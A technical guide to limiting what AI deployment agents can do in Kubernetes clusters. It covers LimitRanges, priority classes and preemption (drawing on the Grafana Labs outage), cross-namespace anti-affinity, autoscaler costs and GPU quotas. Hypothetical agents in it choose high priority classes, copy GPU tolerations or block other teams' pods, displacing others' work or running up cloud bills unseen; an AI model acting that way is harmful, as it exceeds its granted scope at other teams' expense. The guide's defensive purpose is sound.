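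The same pod would fail in agent-dev, where the default limit is also 500m. The error is confusing because the limit it refers to isn't in the agent's manifest. An agent might respond by deleting the request. The pod would then start, but with the default request of 250m, about a third of what the author wanted. The right fix is to declare both figures; in the documentation's example, Kubernetes accepts the pod once its request and limit are both 700m.

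The limit-to-request ratio can cause a similar failure. If a container in agent-dev requests 100m of CPU and declares no limit, it receives the default limit of 500m, which is five times the request. The LimitRange allows only four times. Administrators can reduce such failures by choosing defaults that suit the common container sizes in the namespace, but some requests will always conflict with a fixed default limit. An agent that writes all four figures avoids the problem.

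Defaults become unpredictable when a namespace has two LimitRanges. A pod has to satisfy the minimum, maximum and ratio in both, but Kubernetes does not guarantee which default it will apply. Suppose another administrator adds a LimitRange to agent-dev with a default memory request of 2Gi and a default limit of 4Gi. A pod without figures might then reserve 512Mi or 2Gi, and the quota's memory lines would allow 32 such pods or 8. Even two pods from the same template could differ. Keeping all the sizes for a namespace in one LimitRange prevents this, provided the agent has no permission to create or change LimitRanges.

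### Pods that are already running

Adding a LimitRange doesn't change existing pods. If the cache started before agent-dev had any controls, its containers remain unbounded after the administrator adds both a quota and a LimitRange. Its three pods count toward the quota's pod total but add nothing to the CPU and memory totals, so the quota's usage figures understate the load on the nodes.

Resizing those pods in place can't add the missing requests or limits. Kubernetes classes a pod created without any CPU or memory figures as "BestEffort", and Kubernetes' *Resize CPU and Memory Resources assigned to Containers* explains that a resize can't change that class. The administrator has to replace the pods, for example by restarting the Deployment, and the new ones receive the defaults.

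Lowering a maximum has a delayed effect. Suppose the administrator reduces the container maximum from 2 CPUs to 1 while a service runs with limits of 1.5. Nothing happens until a node fails or someone drains it for maintenance. The controller then tries to create replacement pods from the old template, and the API server refuses them. Before lowering a maximum, the administrator should look for Deployments whose templates exceed the new value.

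Pods that have resource figures can change size while they run. Like the quota, the LimitRange's minimum and maximum apply to the new size, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-1287* (2018), the feature's design document. The document doesn't mention the limit-to-request ratio, so an administrator who relies on it should test it with a resize. The agent can change a request or limit by resizing but can't remove it. A resize also doesn't change the Deployment's template, so a replacement pod starts at the old size.

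The documentation's walkthrough tries to resize a pod to 1,000 CPUs in a namespace without these controls. The API server accepts the request, and the kubelet then marks the resize as infeasible because the node is too small. In agent-dev, the API server would reject the same request immediately.

During a resize, a pod has three sizes at once: what the user requested, what the kubelet has allocated and what the container has. The quota counts the largest. Suppose the agent raises a worker's CPU request from 500m to 2 CPUs on a node that has only 1 CPU free. If the quota has room, the API server accepts the change, and the kubelet defers it until space becomes available. Meanwhile, the quota counts 2 CPUs, although the worker still has its old reservation. If the node could never hold the new size, the kubelet marks the resize as infeasible and the requested figure no longer counts toward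 the quota.

Under the same rule, shrinking a pod does not free quota immediately. If the agent shrinks a pod from 2 CPUs to 500m to make room for another, the quota still counts 2 CPUs until the node has applied the change. Kubernetes may reject the new pod in the meantime, so the agent should wait and retry before concluding that the resize failed.

### Resources declared for a whole pod

A manifest can also declare CPU and memory for a pod as a whole. Kubernetes v1.34 enabled this by default as a beta feature (Kubernetes, 2025). The pod's figures cap what all its containers use together, according to Kubernetes' *Resize CPU and Memory Resources assigned to Pods*. A web server and its log forwarder could share 1Gi of memory without a fixed division between them. Since v1.36, users can also resize these shared limits while the pod runs, through a beta feature enabled by default (Kubernetes,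 2026).

Sources disagree about whether the feature is stable in v1.37. Kubernetes' design document, *KEP-2837* (2024), lists v1.37 as the release in which it becomes stable. Fairwinds' *Kubernetes 1.37 Is Here*, a blog post from a company that manages clusters, reports that it stays in beta, with a stable version expected in v1.38 or v1.39. The Kubernetes release announcement supports Fairwinds, since it describes the newly stable features without mentioning this one. The difference is small in practice because the feature has been on by default since v1.34.

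How the field interacts with ResourceQuota and LimitRange matters more for an agent. According to the guide to namespace defaults, a memory quota requires a memory limit for both the pod and each of its containers, and Kubernetes can calculate the pod's limit by adding up the containers' limits. The guide doesn't cover manifests that declare only a total for the pod. Before an agent uses the field, an administrator should create such a pod in a test namespace with the same quota and LimitRange, then check the stored figures and the quota's usage. Until then, a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can reject manifests that use the field.

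### How often models leave the figures out

No known study from 2025 or 2026 counts how often model-written manifests omit CPU and memory figures or get them wrong, though there is related work.

*Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (2026) describes a model trained to write manifests. Its best version passed 91.5% of the tests, up from 91.0%. That gain was a single test, which implies about 200 tests in total. The remaining errors were mostly violations of the manifest format, such as a storage field in the wrong place or a missing list of verbs in an RBAC rule. A format check can't detect a missing "resources" block because the block is optional, so the pass rate is weak evidence about whether the manifests include resource figures.

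*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares matched pull requests by agents and people in real repositories, which is closer to how a DevOps agent works. It looks for patterns that waste cloud resources, including over-provisioning and missing autoscaling. But its categories come from research on Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, so over-provisioning may mean a machine that is too large rather than a container with the wrong resource request.

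There is more data on manifests that people wrote. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) covers 10,000 valid configuration files from public GitHub repositories, 1,000 for each year from 2015 to 2024. The paper doesn't identify who wrote the files, but people probably wrote most of them, since about 8,000 date from before 2023. Three checking tools found 14,375 distinct problems, or about 1.4 per file, but the paper doesn't give the share of files without requests or limits.

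The study does show that people struggle with this part of Kubernetes. Of roughly 2,600 relevant questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, 21.5% concerned resource management and health checks, a category that includes missing requests and limits. The study also compared early and stable versions of 73 published packages. Maintainers had corrected 55% of the problems in this category, compared with 21% of all problems. Missing figures may therefore be more common in new manifests than in mature ones, and a deployment agent mostly writes new manifests.

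Ghorab and colleagues also asked language models to repair faulty files. GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, corrected 44% of the problems when it received only the file, and 90% when the prompt also named the type of problem. These figures cover all kinds of misconfiguration, but they suggest that an agent will repair a missing limit more reliably after an error message that names the missing field, as the quota's refusal does, than after rereading its own manifest. If a LimitRange sets defaults, the pod starts without that error and the agent gets no sign that it left anything out.

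A repair counted as successful in this test if the file was valid and the tools raised no more warnings. The tools can detect a missing memory limit, but whether 1Gi is enough depends on the program, and the researchers did not run the repaired workloads. Operators can check the stored Deployment templates to see which figures their own agent left out, because the LimitRange writes its defaults only into the pods.

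## The Grafana Labs outage of 2019: priority and preemption

A quota and a LimitRange limit how much CPU and memory an agent's pods can reserve, but they don't determine which pods the scheduler removes when the cluster is full. If all pods have the same priority, the scheduler removes none of them, and a new pod waits for room. If a PriorityClass gives the new pod a higher priority, the scheduler may remove lower-priority pods to make room for it, which is called preemption.

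Grafana Labs' *How a Production Outage Was Caused Using Kubernetes Pod Priorities* (2019) describes an outage caused by the company's mistake with priority classes. No AI agent was involved. An engineer deployed a workload whose configuration didn't mention priority, and an agent could easily do the same.

### How a new workload displaced a production service

Grafana Labs runs a monitoring service for its customers that stores measurements in a program called Cortex. Cortex's Ingester pods hold up to 12 hours of data before writing it to long-term storage. Updating Cortex without downtime temporarily requires one extra Ingester, so that the old pods can hand over their data. Each Ingester requests 4 cores and 15GB of memory, a quarter of a machine. The cluster usually had much more than that free in total, but often not on any single machine.

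Grafana Labs didn't want to keep a quarter of a machine empty, so it decided to give Ingesters a higher priority than smaller pods that hold no data. During an update, the extra Ingester would displace a few small pods, which would restart in the gaps on other machines. This is a normal use of preemption. When the feature became stable, Kubernetes (2019) recommended it for critical workloads as an alternative to paying for idle capacity.

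On Thursday 18 July 2019, after about a week of trials on an internal cluster, Grafana Labs added four priority classes to its clusters: critical, high, medium and low. It reserved "critical" for monitoring jobs, intended "high" for Ingesters, and made "medium" the default for pods that named no class. A new default doesn't change existing pods, so the production Ingesters, which were already running without a class, still had a priority of zero.

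The next day, an engineer started a separate Cortex installation for a large customer. Its configuration specified no priority class, so its pods received medium priority. The cluster had too little room for them, so the scheduler removed a production Ingester to make room for one of the new pods. The production service's controller created a replacement, which also received medium priority and displaced another production Ingester. This continued until the scheduler had removed all the production Ingesters.

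The damage spread so far because each displaced pod's replacement could displace another old pod. Suppose six old Ingesters with priority zero fill a cluster, and one new Ingester arrives with medium priority. It displaces the first old pod, whose medium-priority replacement displaces the second, and so on. After six rounds, every running pod has medium priority and the last replacement has to wait. All six production pods have had to stop because the cluster was one place short.

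Cortex keeps three copies of each series of measurements and doesn't write to Ingesters that are shutting down. Many were shutting down at once, so it couldn't make enough copies, and writes failed. The on-call engineer received an alert within 4 minutes. About 5 minutes later, the team had found the cause and added machines, and the Ingesters were working again 5 minutes after that. It took roughly 10 more minutes to fix the proxies in front of Cortex, which had run out of memory when requests rose more than tenfold. Grafana Labs attributes that rise to overly aggressive retries by customers' servers.

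The outage lasted 26 minutes. No data was lost, because the Ingesters wrote out what they held in memory and the customers' servers stored new measurements until they could resume sending them. Grafana Labs then gave the production Ingesters high priority and acknowledged that it should have done so before setting the default. It had considered the original change too minor for a design document. It now requires a design document and more reviewers for every change to configuration outside a namespace.

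A quota on the new workload's namespace would have only partly protected the cluster. The quota in agent-dev allows one Ingester of this size, because two would exceed its 16Gi limit on memory requests. But one is enough to start the cascade, because the production service's own replacement pods cause the later preemptions, and those pods count against a different quota or none.

Administrators can prevent such a cascade by assigning priority classes to the important services and replacing their pods before introducing a default class, or by choosing a default class that never preempts. With such a default, the customer's new Ingesters would have waited until someone added machines.

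### How the scheduler makes room

A PriorityClass links a name to an integer, and pods with higher numbers have higher priority. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption*, administrators can choose any value from -2,147,483,648 to 1,000,000,000. Two built-in classes for essential components, "system-cluster-critical" (2,000,000,000) and "system-node-critical" (2,000,001,000), rank above that range. Only one class can be the cluster-wide default. Without a default, pods that name no class have priority zero.

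Pods waiting for a node stand in a queue ordered by priority. Preemption then works as follows:

1. The scheduler takes a pod from the queue and looks for a node that meets its requests and other requirements.
2. If there is none, the scheduler looks for nodes where the pod would fit without any of the lower-priority pods. It considers each node separately and won't remove a pod from one node to make another node suitable.
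3. If several nodes qualify, it prefers the one whose victims have the lowest priority. It removes only as many pods as necessary.
4. It records the chosen node in the waiting pod's status and tells the victims to stop. They have a grace period, 30 seconds by default, to finish their work before Kubernetes kills them.
5. When the victims have gone, the scheduler can place the waiting pod. It may use another node if one becomes free sooner, and a new pod with an even higher priority may take the space first.

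The Kubernetes documentation suggests a short grace period, or none, for low-priority pods to free their space sooner. That suits a worker that can repeat its job, but an Ingester needs time to save its data.

A priority class with the setting "preemptionPolicy: Never" moves its pods ahead of lower-priority pods in the queue but doesn't let them displace running pods. The documentation recommends it for a data science job that should start soon without destroying work in progress. Such a pod can still wait a long time, and higher-priority pods can still displace it. The scheduler also retries it less often after failed attempts, so a lower-priority pod may start first.

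A PodDisruptionBudget gives only limited protection against preemption. It limits how many pods of an application may be down at once because of voluntary disruptions such as maintenance. The scheduler tries to choose victims without breaking a budget, but breaks it if there is no other way to place the waiting pod. If another team has three replicas and a budget that allows one to be missing, an agent's high-priority pods could still displace two. To avoid breaking a budget, the scheduler may also remove pods on another node that have higher priority than the protected ones.

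Priority matters less when a node runs short of memory. The kubelet ranks pods for eviction first by whether they are using more memory than they requested, then by priority. It won't evict a low-priority worker that stays within its memory request, but it may evict a high-priority pod that exceeds its own.

Kubernetes v1.37 extends preemption to pods that grow in place, through an alpha feature that is off by default. When it is on and a resize doesn't fit on the node, the scheduler can remove lower-priority pods from that node instead of making the resize wait. An agent could then displace other teams' work without creating a new pod. Administrators who turn the feature on can exclude individual nodes from it.

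### Sixteen workers and four free CPUs

Suppose the agent sets the worker Deployment from the earlier example to 16 replicas, which together request 8 CPUs. The quota in agent-dev allows this, but the cluster has only 4 CPUs free. If memory isn't scarce and the free CPU is in usable pieces, the result depends on the workers' priority compared with that of the other teams' pods:

| Priority of the workers | Start at once | Wait | CPU taken from others |
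|---|---|---|---|
| lower or equal | 8 | 8 | none |
| higher, never preempts | 8 | 8, near the front of the queue | none |
| higher, may preempt | 8 | 8, until their victims stop | at least 4 CPUs |

The last row assumes that the cluster has enough lower-priority work to displace. Its figure is a minimum because the scheduler removes whole pods. If the other teams' pods request 1.5 CPUs each, removing one makes room for three workers. Eight workers therefore displace three pods, which had reserved 4.5 CPUs in total.

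Fragmented free space makes the result worse. Suppose the 4 free CPUs are spread over ten nodes, with 0.4 CPU free on each. No worker fits on any node, so at the lowest priority all 16 wait. At a higher priority, each worker has to displace other pods. If those pods request half a CPU each, every worker replaces one, and the agent displaces 8 CPUs of work while the original 4 remain unused.

The agent may never notice that its workers displaced other teams' pods. Once those pods have stopped, its Deployment shows 16 of 16 workers ready. Kubernetes records the preemptions as events in the other teams' namespaces, which a Role limited to agent-dev can't read. Those teams' controllers create replacement pods, which stay pending until there is room but still count in full against the teams' quotas.

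For an agent that runs tests or development services, the administrator can create a class below the usual zero:

```yaml
apiVersion: scheduling.k8s.io/v1
kind: PriorityClass
metadata:
  name: agent-low
value: -100
preemptionPolicy: Never
globalDefault: false
description: "For pods that AI agents deploy."
```

Pods in this class use spare capacity and are preempted when another team needs it. The class needs a value below zero because, at zero, the agent's pods would have the same priority as pods with no class, and neither group could preempt the other. Priority can also affect whether a node autoscaler adds machines for waiting pods.

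### Restricting the classes an agent can use

Even after the low class is created, the agent can write "priorityClassName: high" in a Deployment's template, and RBAC won't stop it. Withholding permission to create PriorityClasses doesn't help if a high class already exists. The agent might choose that class just because a developer describes a job as urgent.

The Kubernetes documentation warns that untrusted users could create pods at the highest priorities and recommends ResourceQuota to prevent it. A quota can have a scope that limits it to pods of certain classes, and a cap of zero then bans those classes from the namespace:

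```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: no-high-priority
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  hard:
    pods: "0"
  scopeSelector:
    matchExpressions:
    - scopeName: PriorityClass
      operator: In
      values: [high, system-cluster-critical, system-node-critical]
```

The existing quota stays in place. If the agent now submits a Deployment with high priority, the API server accepts the Deployment but refuses its pods, as it does when the namespace has used up its CPU quota.

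This quota covers only the classes it names, so if someone later creates a class called "urgent", the agent can use it until the administrator adds it to the quota. Kubernetes also has a "NotIn" operator, which could ban every class except agent-low. The documentation's priority examples use only "In", so an administrator should test how "NotIn" treats pods that name no class.

A cap above zero allows limited use. For example, it might allow the agent two high-priority pods that together request up to 1 CPU. These pods would also count against the general quota.

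Kubernetes lists ten resources that a priority-scoped quota can track: the number of pods, and nine measures of CPU, memory and temporary local storage. GPUs aren't on the list, so an administrator can't use this scope to let an agent have four GPUs at low priority but only one at high priority. The closest alternative is to cap the number of high-priority pods and separately limit GPUs for the whole namespace. An administrator can still ban high-priority GPU use completely by setting the pod cap to zero, which excludes all high-priority pods, including those with GPUs.

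#### Denying a class by default

The ban has to be repeated in every namespace, and a new namespace starts without it. A setting in the API server reverses this: no namespace may use the class unless it has a quota that matches the class. The administrator puts the setting in an admission configuration file, under the ResourceQuota controller, and gives the API server the file's path when it starts. The Kubernetes documentation shows a complete file. For the three classes banned above, the part that matters is:

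```yaml
limitedResources:
- resource: pods
  matchScopes:
  - operator: In
    scopeName: PriorityClass
    values: [high, system-cluster-critical, system-node-critical]
```

The administrator then creates matching quotas in the namespaces that need these classes, including kube-system, since critical pods for the cluster's own components run there. In all other namespaces, the API server rejects pods that name one of the three classes. Pods that name another class, or none, aren't affected.

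With this setting, anyone who can create a quota can also use the class, which is another reason to leave quota creation out of the agent's Role.

The two built-in classes belong in the file because Kubernetes no longer confines them to kube-system. According to the v1.17 release note, quoted in a Wikimedia engineering task, critical pods can run in other namespaces unless administrators add such a file and create a matching quota in kube-system. On a cluster with neither, a pod in agent-dev could use the highest priority in Kubernetes.

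#### Managed clusters

Many organizations rent clusters from a cloud provider that runs the control plane, so they can't change how the API server starts. AWS's *Advanced Kubernetes control plane configuration* lists five parameters that customers of EKS, its Kubernetes service, can adjust. The parameters include how long the cluster keeps events and how the scheduler spreads pods over nodes, but not the admission configuration.

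AKS, Azure's Kubernetes service, runs the ResourceQuota controller, but customers can't modify the list of admission controllers, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)*. The answer doesn't mention the configuration file for ResourceQuota, so it leaves some doubt about whether customers can change that file.

GKE, Google's Kubernetes service, appears to deny the two built-in classes by default. Google Cloud's *Manage the GPU Stack with the NVIDIA GPU Operator* tells users to create a quota of 100 pods for these classes in a new namespace before installing the software, and NVIDIA gives the same instruction. Without such a quota, a user would probably get an error like the one amarjotsingh reported in *Installation of Karpenter on GKE Cluster*: "insufficient quota to match these scopes", followed by the names of both classes. Google's guide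 doesn't explain why the quota is necessary or show that customers can extend the rule to their own classes, such as "high".

Administrators of managed clusters should therefore not rely on the API server setting unless their provider confirms that they can use it. The quota with a cap of zero is an ordinary object and doesn't depend on the setting. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy could also reject pods in agent namespaces that name any priority class except agent-low, whichever account creates them.

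An administrator can also assign the class automatically. Kyverno is a policy engine that can change objects during admission, and its sample policy *Add Pod priorityClassName* adds a class called "non-production" to workloads in every namespace that lacks the label "env=production". An administrator who adapts it should check whether it replaces a class the agent has already named, because a policy that fills only empty fields would leave the class "high" in place.

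### Priority for an agent that repairs outages

Low priority is a poor choice for some agents. A repair agent may have to start a pod when the cluster is full, and at low priority that pod would wait behind the workloads that caused the problem. If the agent runs as a low-priority pod in the cluster, a surge of higher-priority pods could preempt it when the operators need it.

Kubernetes has the same problem with its own components. According to Kubernetes' *Guaranteed Scheduling For Critical Add-On Pods*, a cluster may stop working properly if a component such as its DNS service is evicted and can't be rescheduled. Marking such a pod as critical doesn't rule out eviction, but it keeps the pod from becoming permanently unavailable. Grafana Labs reserved its highest priority class for monitoring jobs for similar reasons.

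The agent's own pod and the pods it deploys can have different priorities. The administrator can run the agent in a separate namespace with a quota that allows one small high-priority pod. This keeps the agent running without giving high priority to everything it creates. The agent should not have permission to create pods or Deployments in that namespace, or it could use that quota for another pod.

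Most repairs don't require the agent to choose a priority. If it corrects the image or memory limit of a production Deployment, the new pods keep the class already in the template. For diagnostic tools and temporary replacements, a small allowance at high priority may be enough, such as the two pods and 1 CPU mentioned above. A small allowance also limits how much the agent can displace directly if its diagnosis is wrong.

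A priority class that never preempts is safer, but in a full cluster its pods have to wait until something else stops or someone adds a machine. This is a reasonable compromise for an agent that can wait a few minutes. Grafana Labs resolved its outage by adding machines, and a repair agent that raised priorities instead would have displaced even more pods.

### Placement rules that block other namespaces

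A pod can also keep other pods off nodes without displacing them. An anti-affinity rule prevents a pod from running alongside pods with certain labels, either on the same node or in a larger group of machines such as a data center zone. Teams use these rules to spread replicas so that one failure doesn't stop them all. A rule normally applies only to pods in the same namespace, but the fields "namespaces" and "namespaceSelector" can extend it to others. While the pod runs, the scheduler also won't place new pods with those labels on that node or in that group.

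Suppose a developer asks the agent to keep the web service away from heavy batch jobs. The agent writes a rule against pods labeled "batch" in all namespaces and applies it to whole zones instead of single nodes. During the day no batch jobs are running, so the service's three replicas start, one in each of the cluster's three zones. In the evening, other teams' batch jobs can't be scheduled, even if most of the machines are idle. The web service uses only 0.75 CPU of its quota, so the compute caps don't prevent this.

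Kubernetes provides a quota scope for this problem. The following quota bans rules that reach into other namespaces:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: no-cross-namespace-affinity
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  hard:
    pods: "0"
  scopeSelector:
    matchExpressions:
    - scopeName: CrossNamespacePodAffinity
      operator: Exists
```

The agent can still spread its own replicas, because rules that apply only within agent-dev don't match this scope. The ban also covers affinity rules, which place pods near others, if they set either of the two fields.

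Administrators who control the API server can deny these rules by default through the same configuration file that restricts priority classes. A namespace that needs such rules then requires a quota with this scope and a cap at least as high as the number of pods that use them.

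## A small pod on an expensive node: GPUs, node pools and storage

Placement rules can also raise the bill. A pod that fits on no existing node has to wait. Many cloud clusters run a node autoscaler, which adds nodes when the scheduler can't place pods and removes idle ones, so a waiting pod can cause it to start another machine that the cloud provider charges for. A ResourceQuota doesn't cap that charge, because it counts CPUs and memory and, according to the Kubernetes documentation, "creates no restrictions around nodes".

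Suppose a developer asks the agent to make the web service survive the failure of any node. The agent raises the Deployment from 3 replicas to 20 and adds an anti-affinity rule that prevents two replicas from sharing a node. Each pod requests 250m of CPU and 64Mi of memory, so the 20 pods request 5 CPUs and 1.25Gi in total, within the quota of 8 CPUs and 16Gi. A single 8-CPU node could hold them all, but the rule means they need 20 nodes.

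### How a waiting pod leads to a new machine

Kubernetes' *Node Autoscaling* describes the two autoscalers that the project sponsors, Cluster Autoscaler and Karpenter. Cluster Autoscaler adds machines to node pools (groups of machines of the same type) that an administrator has set up in advance. Karpenter chooses the machine type itself, within constraints that the administrator writes into an object called a NodePool. Both respond to a waiting pod in much the same way:

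1. The API server admits the pod and counts its 250m against the quota.
2. The scheduler finds no suitable node and marks the pod as unschedulable.
3. The autoscaler works out from the pod's requests and placement rules what kind of new node would fit it.
4. The autoscaler orders a virtual machine from the cloud provider, using its own credentials.
5. The machine joins the cluster as a node, and the scheduler places the pod there.

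The agent can do this without permission over nodes or an account with the cloud provider. Some clusters have an autoscaler that nobody on the team installed. For example, according to AWS's *Scale cluster compute with Karpenter and Cluster Autoscaler*, EKS Auto Mode creates a node whenever a pod can't fit onto the existing ones.

Cluster Autoscaler adds nodes faster than it removes them. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it should react within 30 seconds on clusters of fewer than 100 nodes, and a machine on Google's cloud then usually takes 3 to 4 minutes to become usable. On GKE it creates all the nodes it needs in parallel, so 20 take little longer than one. By default, it removes a node only after the node has been unneeded for 10 minutes. It won't remove the 20 web nodes while the Deployment exists, even though each is almost idle, because their pods can't run on any other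 node. The FAQ warns that workloads limited to one pod per node always block the removal of their nodes.

The agent can get most of the resilience without the extra nodes. Anti-affinity has a "preferred" form, under which the scheduler separates the replicas where it can and otherwise puts several on one node. If the cluster already has six nodes with enough room, the 20 replicas spread over those six and no pod waits for a new node. A service that needs strict separation can usually manage with three replicas, which require at most three new nodes.

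### What twenty pods can cost

In the ordinary case each pod leads to at most one new node, and the autoscaler stops at the pool's maximum size. If $P$ is the quota's cap on pods, $M$ the pool's maximum and $c$ the hourly price of one node, the namespace's hourly exposure is at most

$$\min(P, M) \times c$$

Prices vary by provider, region and date, so the table assumes round figures of \$0.50 an hour for an ordinary node and \$15 an hour for a GPU node. Operators should substitute their own provider's current prices. The weekend lasts 62 hours, from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday.

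| Pool maximum | Nodes | Ordinary nodes, per hour | GPU nodes, per hour | GPU nodes, one weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | \$2 | \$60 | \$3,720 |
| 12 | 12 | \$6 | \$180 | \$11,160 |
| 20 or more | 20 | \$10 | \$300 | \$18,600 |

The quota shows 5 CPUs used in every row because pending pods count in full. If the agent can reach several pools, in the worst case its pods fill the most expensive one first. With a GPU pool capped at 8 nodes and a large ordinary pool, 20 pods could start 8 GPU nodes and 12 ordinary ones, for \$126 an hour.

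An administrator can easily set a higher maximum than intended. Google Cloud's *About GKE cluster autoscaling* explains that the flag "--max-nodes" applies to each zone. A value of 4 in a cluster with three zones therefore allows 12 nodes, which is the second row of the table, not the first. The flag "--total-max-nodes" caps the whole pool. For another provider's clusters, Crusoe's *CMK Cluster Autoscaler Best practices and Known Limitations* warns that the autoscaler treats any pool left out of its settings as having a range of 1 to 254 nodes. To keep a pool at a fixed size, the administrator has to list it with the same minimum and maximum.

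#### When one pod starts several machines

One waiting pod can trigger several new nodes, so the pod quota doesn't strictly cap the number of nodes. Some network software puts a temporary mark called a taint on each new node to keep ordinary pods away until the network is ready. Karpenter's *NodePools* tells administrators to declare these startup taints in the NodePool. If they don't, Karpenter treats each new node as unusable for the waiting pod and keeps ordering more.

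A wrong estimate of a node's size can have the same result. The blog post *inifinite node scaling with psg on karpenter*, by umi0410, describes an application update on EKS during which Karpenter kept adding nodes without end. Karpenter had calculated that a new node would have enough memory for the pods, but the kubelet on the node reported a different amount, and the scheduler didn't place them there. The post traces the fault to Karpenter versions before 1.6.0 with particular network settings. This is one engineer's account, though the mechanism matches the one in Karpenter's own warning. A limit on the NodePool would have helped in both situations, but a tighter pod quota would not.

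Some node pools also scale only as a unit. GKE can join many machines with TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, into one pool with a fixed layout. In Google Cloud's example, the layout needs 64 nodes, and the autoscaler keeps the pool at either 0 or 64. A workload that makes this pool scale up starts 64 machines, however many pods the namespace has.

Correcting a mistake can also briefly raise the cost. If the agent moves its 20 pods from GPU nodes to ordinary ones, up to 20 ordinary nodes start while the GPU nodes keep running for their 10 idle minutes.

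### Keeping small pods off GPU nodes

The agent may also request an expensive type of machine specifically. It can do this with a node selector, a manifest field that restricts a pod to nodes with a certain label, such as a machine type. Suppose a developer wants the web service to run close to a model server to cut network delay. The model server runs on GPU nodes, so the agent copies the placement lines from the model server's manifest and leaves out the GPU request, which the web service doesn't need. The new pods can now run only on GPU nodes, and the autoscaler adds more of those if the existing ones are full.

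A GPU quota of zero blocks only pods that request a GPU, so it doesn't keep a small pod off a GPU node. For resources other than CPU and memory, a quota ignores pods that request none of the resource, so the API server admits a pod that requests 250m of CPU and no GPU.

Taints are the usual way to reserve nodes. A pod can run on a tainted node only if its manifest contains a matching toleration. Karpenter's documentation isolates expensive hardware by putting this taint on a GPU NodePool:

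```yaml
taints:
- key: nvidia.com/gpu
  value: "true"
  effect: NoSchedule
```

The taint prevents accidents with manifests that contain no node settings. When several pools could fit a waiting pod, Cluster Autoscaler chooses one at random by default, so an untainted GPU pool may grow to run an ordinary web server. An option that picks the cheapest pool works on only a few providers. GKE's autoscaler compares prices, but may choose a more expensive pool if that pool's machines are easier to obtain. It also prioritizes a pool with an unused reservation, even when that pool isn't the most efficient choice.

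But a toleration is a field in the manifest, and in the example the agent copied it along with the node selector. RBAC can't restrict it, so the administrator also needs an admission rule, for instance a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy that rejects any pod in agent-dev with a toleration for the GPU taint. The rule also has to reject tolerations that name no key and use the operator "Exists", because those match every taint. It still protects only the pools that someone has tainted.

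With Karpenter, the administrator can also limit the price of a single node. A pod may name an instance type, but Karpenter launches it only if the NodePool's constraints allow it. A NodePool with an empty list of requirements accepts every machine type the provider sells. Karpenter's documentation recommends restricting most NodePools to compute, general-purpose and memory-optimized families, which excludes GPU machines. Its sample configuration also restricts machines to 4, 8, 16 or 32 CPUs, so a small pod can't trigger the launch of a larger machine.

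### Quotas for GPUs under two allocation systems

Device quotas are still necessary for pods that do request GPUs, and the right quota entry depends on how the cluster allocates the devices.

Under the older system, a program called a device plugin runs on each node and reports how many devices the node has, under a name such as "nvidia.com/gpu". Kubernetes calls these devices extended resources. A pod requests a number of them, and the quota line "requests.nvidia.com/gpu" caps the total that pods in the namespace can request. There is no matching quota line for limits because Kubernetes doesn't allow containers to use more of these devices than they request.

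The newer system is Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA). Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation* marks it as stable in v1.35 and explains that device drivers and administrators define device classes, from which workloads claim devices. The design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-4381*, gives each device a name and a set of attributes, so a claim can select a device by its properties instead of just requesting a number of devices.

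The two systems overlap. A device class can declare an extended resource name, and if the cluster has that feature turned on, a pod can request a DRA device in the old way. The Kubernetes documentation uses a class called "examplegpu" with the extended name "example.com/gpu". Three quota lines then apply to the same devices:

| Quota line | Where the name comes from |
|---|---|
| examplegpu.deviceclass.resource.k8s.io/devices | the device class |
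| requests.example.com/gpu | the extended name that the class declares |
| requests.deviceclass.resource.kubernetes.io/examplegpu | an extended name that Kubernetes derives from the class |

Each device counts once toward each of the three lines, no matter how the pod requested it. A namespace with a cap of 4 on each line can use 4 devices, not 12. If the caps are 4, 2 and 4, it can use 2.

The line with the declared name also counts devices from a device plugin, which matters while a cluster is moving from plugins to DRA. Suppose all three caps are 4 and the agent has three GPUs from nodes that still use a plugin. It can claim one more through DRA, but the API server refuses the next claim, even though the device-class line shows only 1 of 4 used. An agent or administrator who looks only at that line will think three devices remain.

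#### Devices the quota doesn't name

A quota caps only the device types it names. The quota in agent-dev has no device line, so the agent may request any number of GPUs that its pods can reach. If the administrator adds "requests.nvidia.com/gpu: 0" and another team later installs AMD cards under "amd.com/gpu", the agent can use those without limit. A new device class is also uncapped, even if it selects the same physical cards as one the quota already covers.

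A quota has no line that covers all devices, so whoever installs a new device type should also add a cap for it to every agent's namespace. For DRA, an administrator can also use the general object-count syntax. The line `count/resourceclaims.resource.k8s.io: 0` should keep all DRA claims out of a namespace, regardless of class. It should also block pods that request a DRA device by its extended resource name, because the scheduler creates a claim for them. Both effects are worth testing in a test namespace. The line doesn't cover devices from a device plugin.

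### Limits in the autoscaler

A pool maximum or an autoscaler limit caps the number of machines, whatever the pods request. The administrator usually has to set one, because the defaults are very loose. Cluster Autoscaler's default cap for the whole cluster is 320,000 CPU cores, and its flag for capping GPUs works only on GKE, according to the FAQ. A Karpenter NodePool has no limit by default, which leaves the cloud provider's account quota as the only ceiling. The administrator can cap a NodePool's CPUs, memory, GPUs or number of nodes, but Karpenter checks these limits with a delay and may exceed them when many nodes start at once. Twenty pods submitted together can cause this, so the limit should be somewhat below what the budget allows.

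GKE has a finer control for clusters from version 1.36.2-gke.2064000. Google Cloud's *Configure granular resource limits* introduces CapacityQuota, an object that caps the resources of all nodes with certain labels. This one allows four GPUs of one model in the whole cluster:

```yaml
apiVersion: autoscaling.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: CapacityQuota
metadata:
  name: t4-gpus
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels:
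      cloud.google.com/gke-accelerator: nvidia-tesla-t4
  limits:
    resources:
      nvidia.com/gpu: 4
```

A CapacityQuota counts whole nodes, whereas a ResourceQuota counts what pods request. In Google Cloud's test of the feature, the cap is 8 CPUs and 16 pods request 500m each, exactly 8 CPUs in total. A ResourceQuota of 8 CPUs would admit all 16 pods. Under the CapacityQuota, some stay pending because every node reserves part of its CPU for system components, so running all 16 would require nodes with more than 8 CPUs in total.

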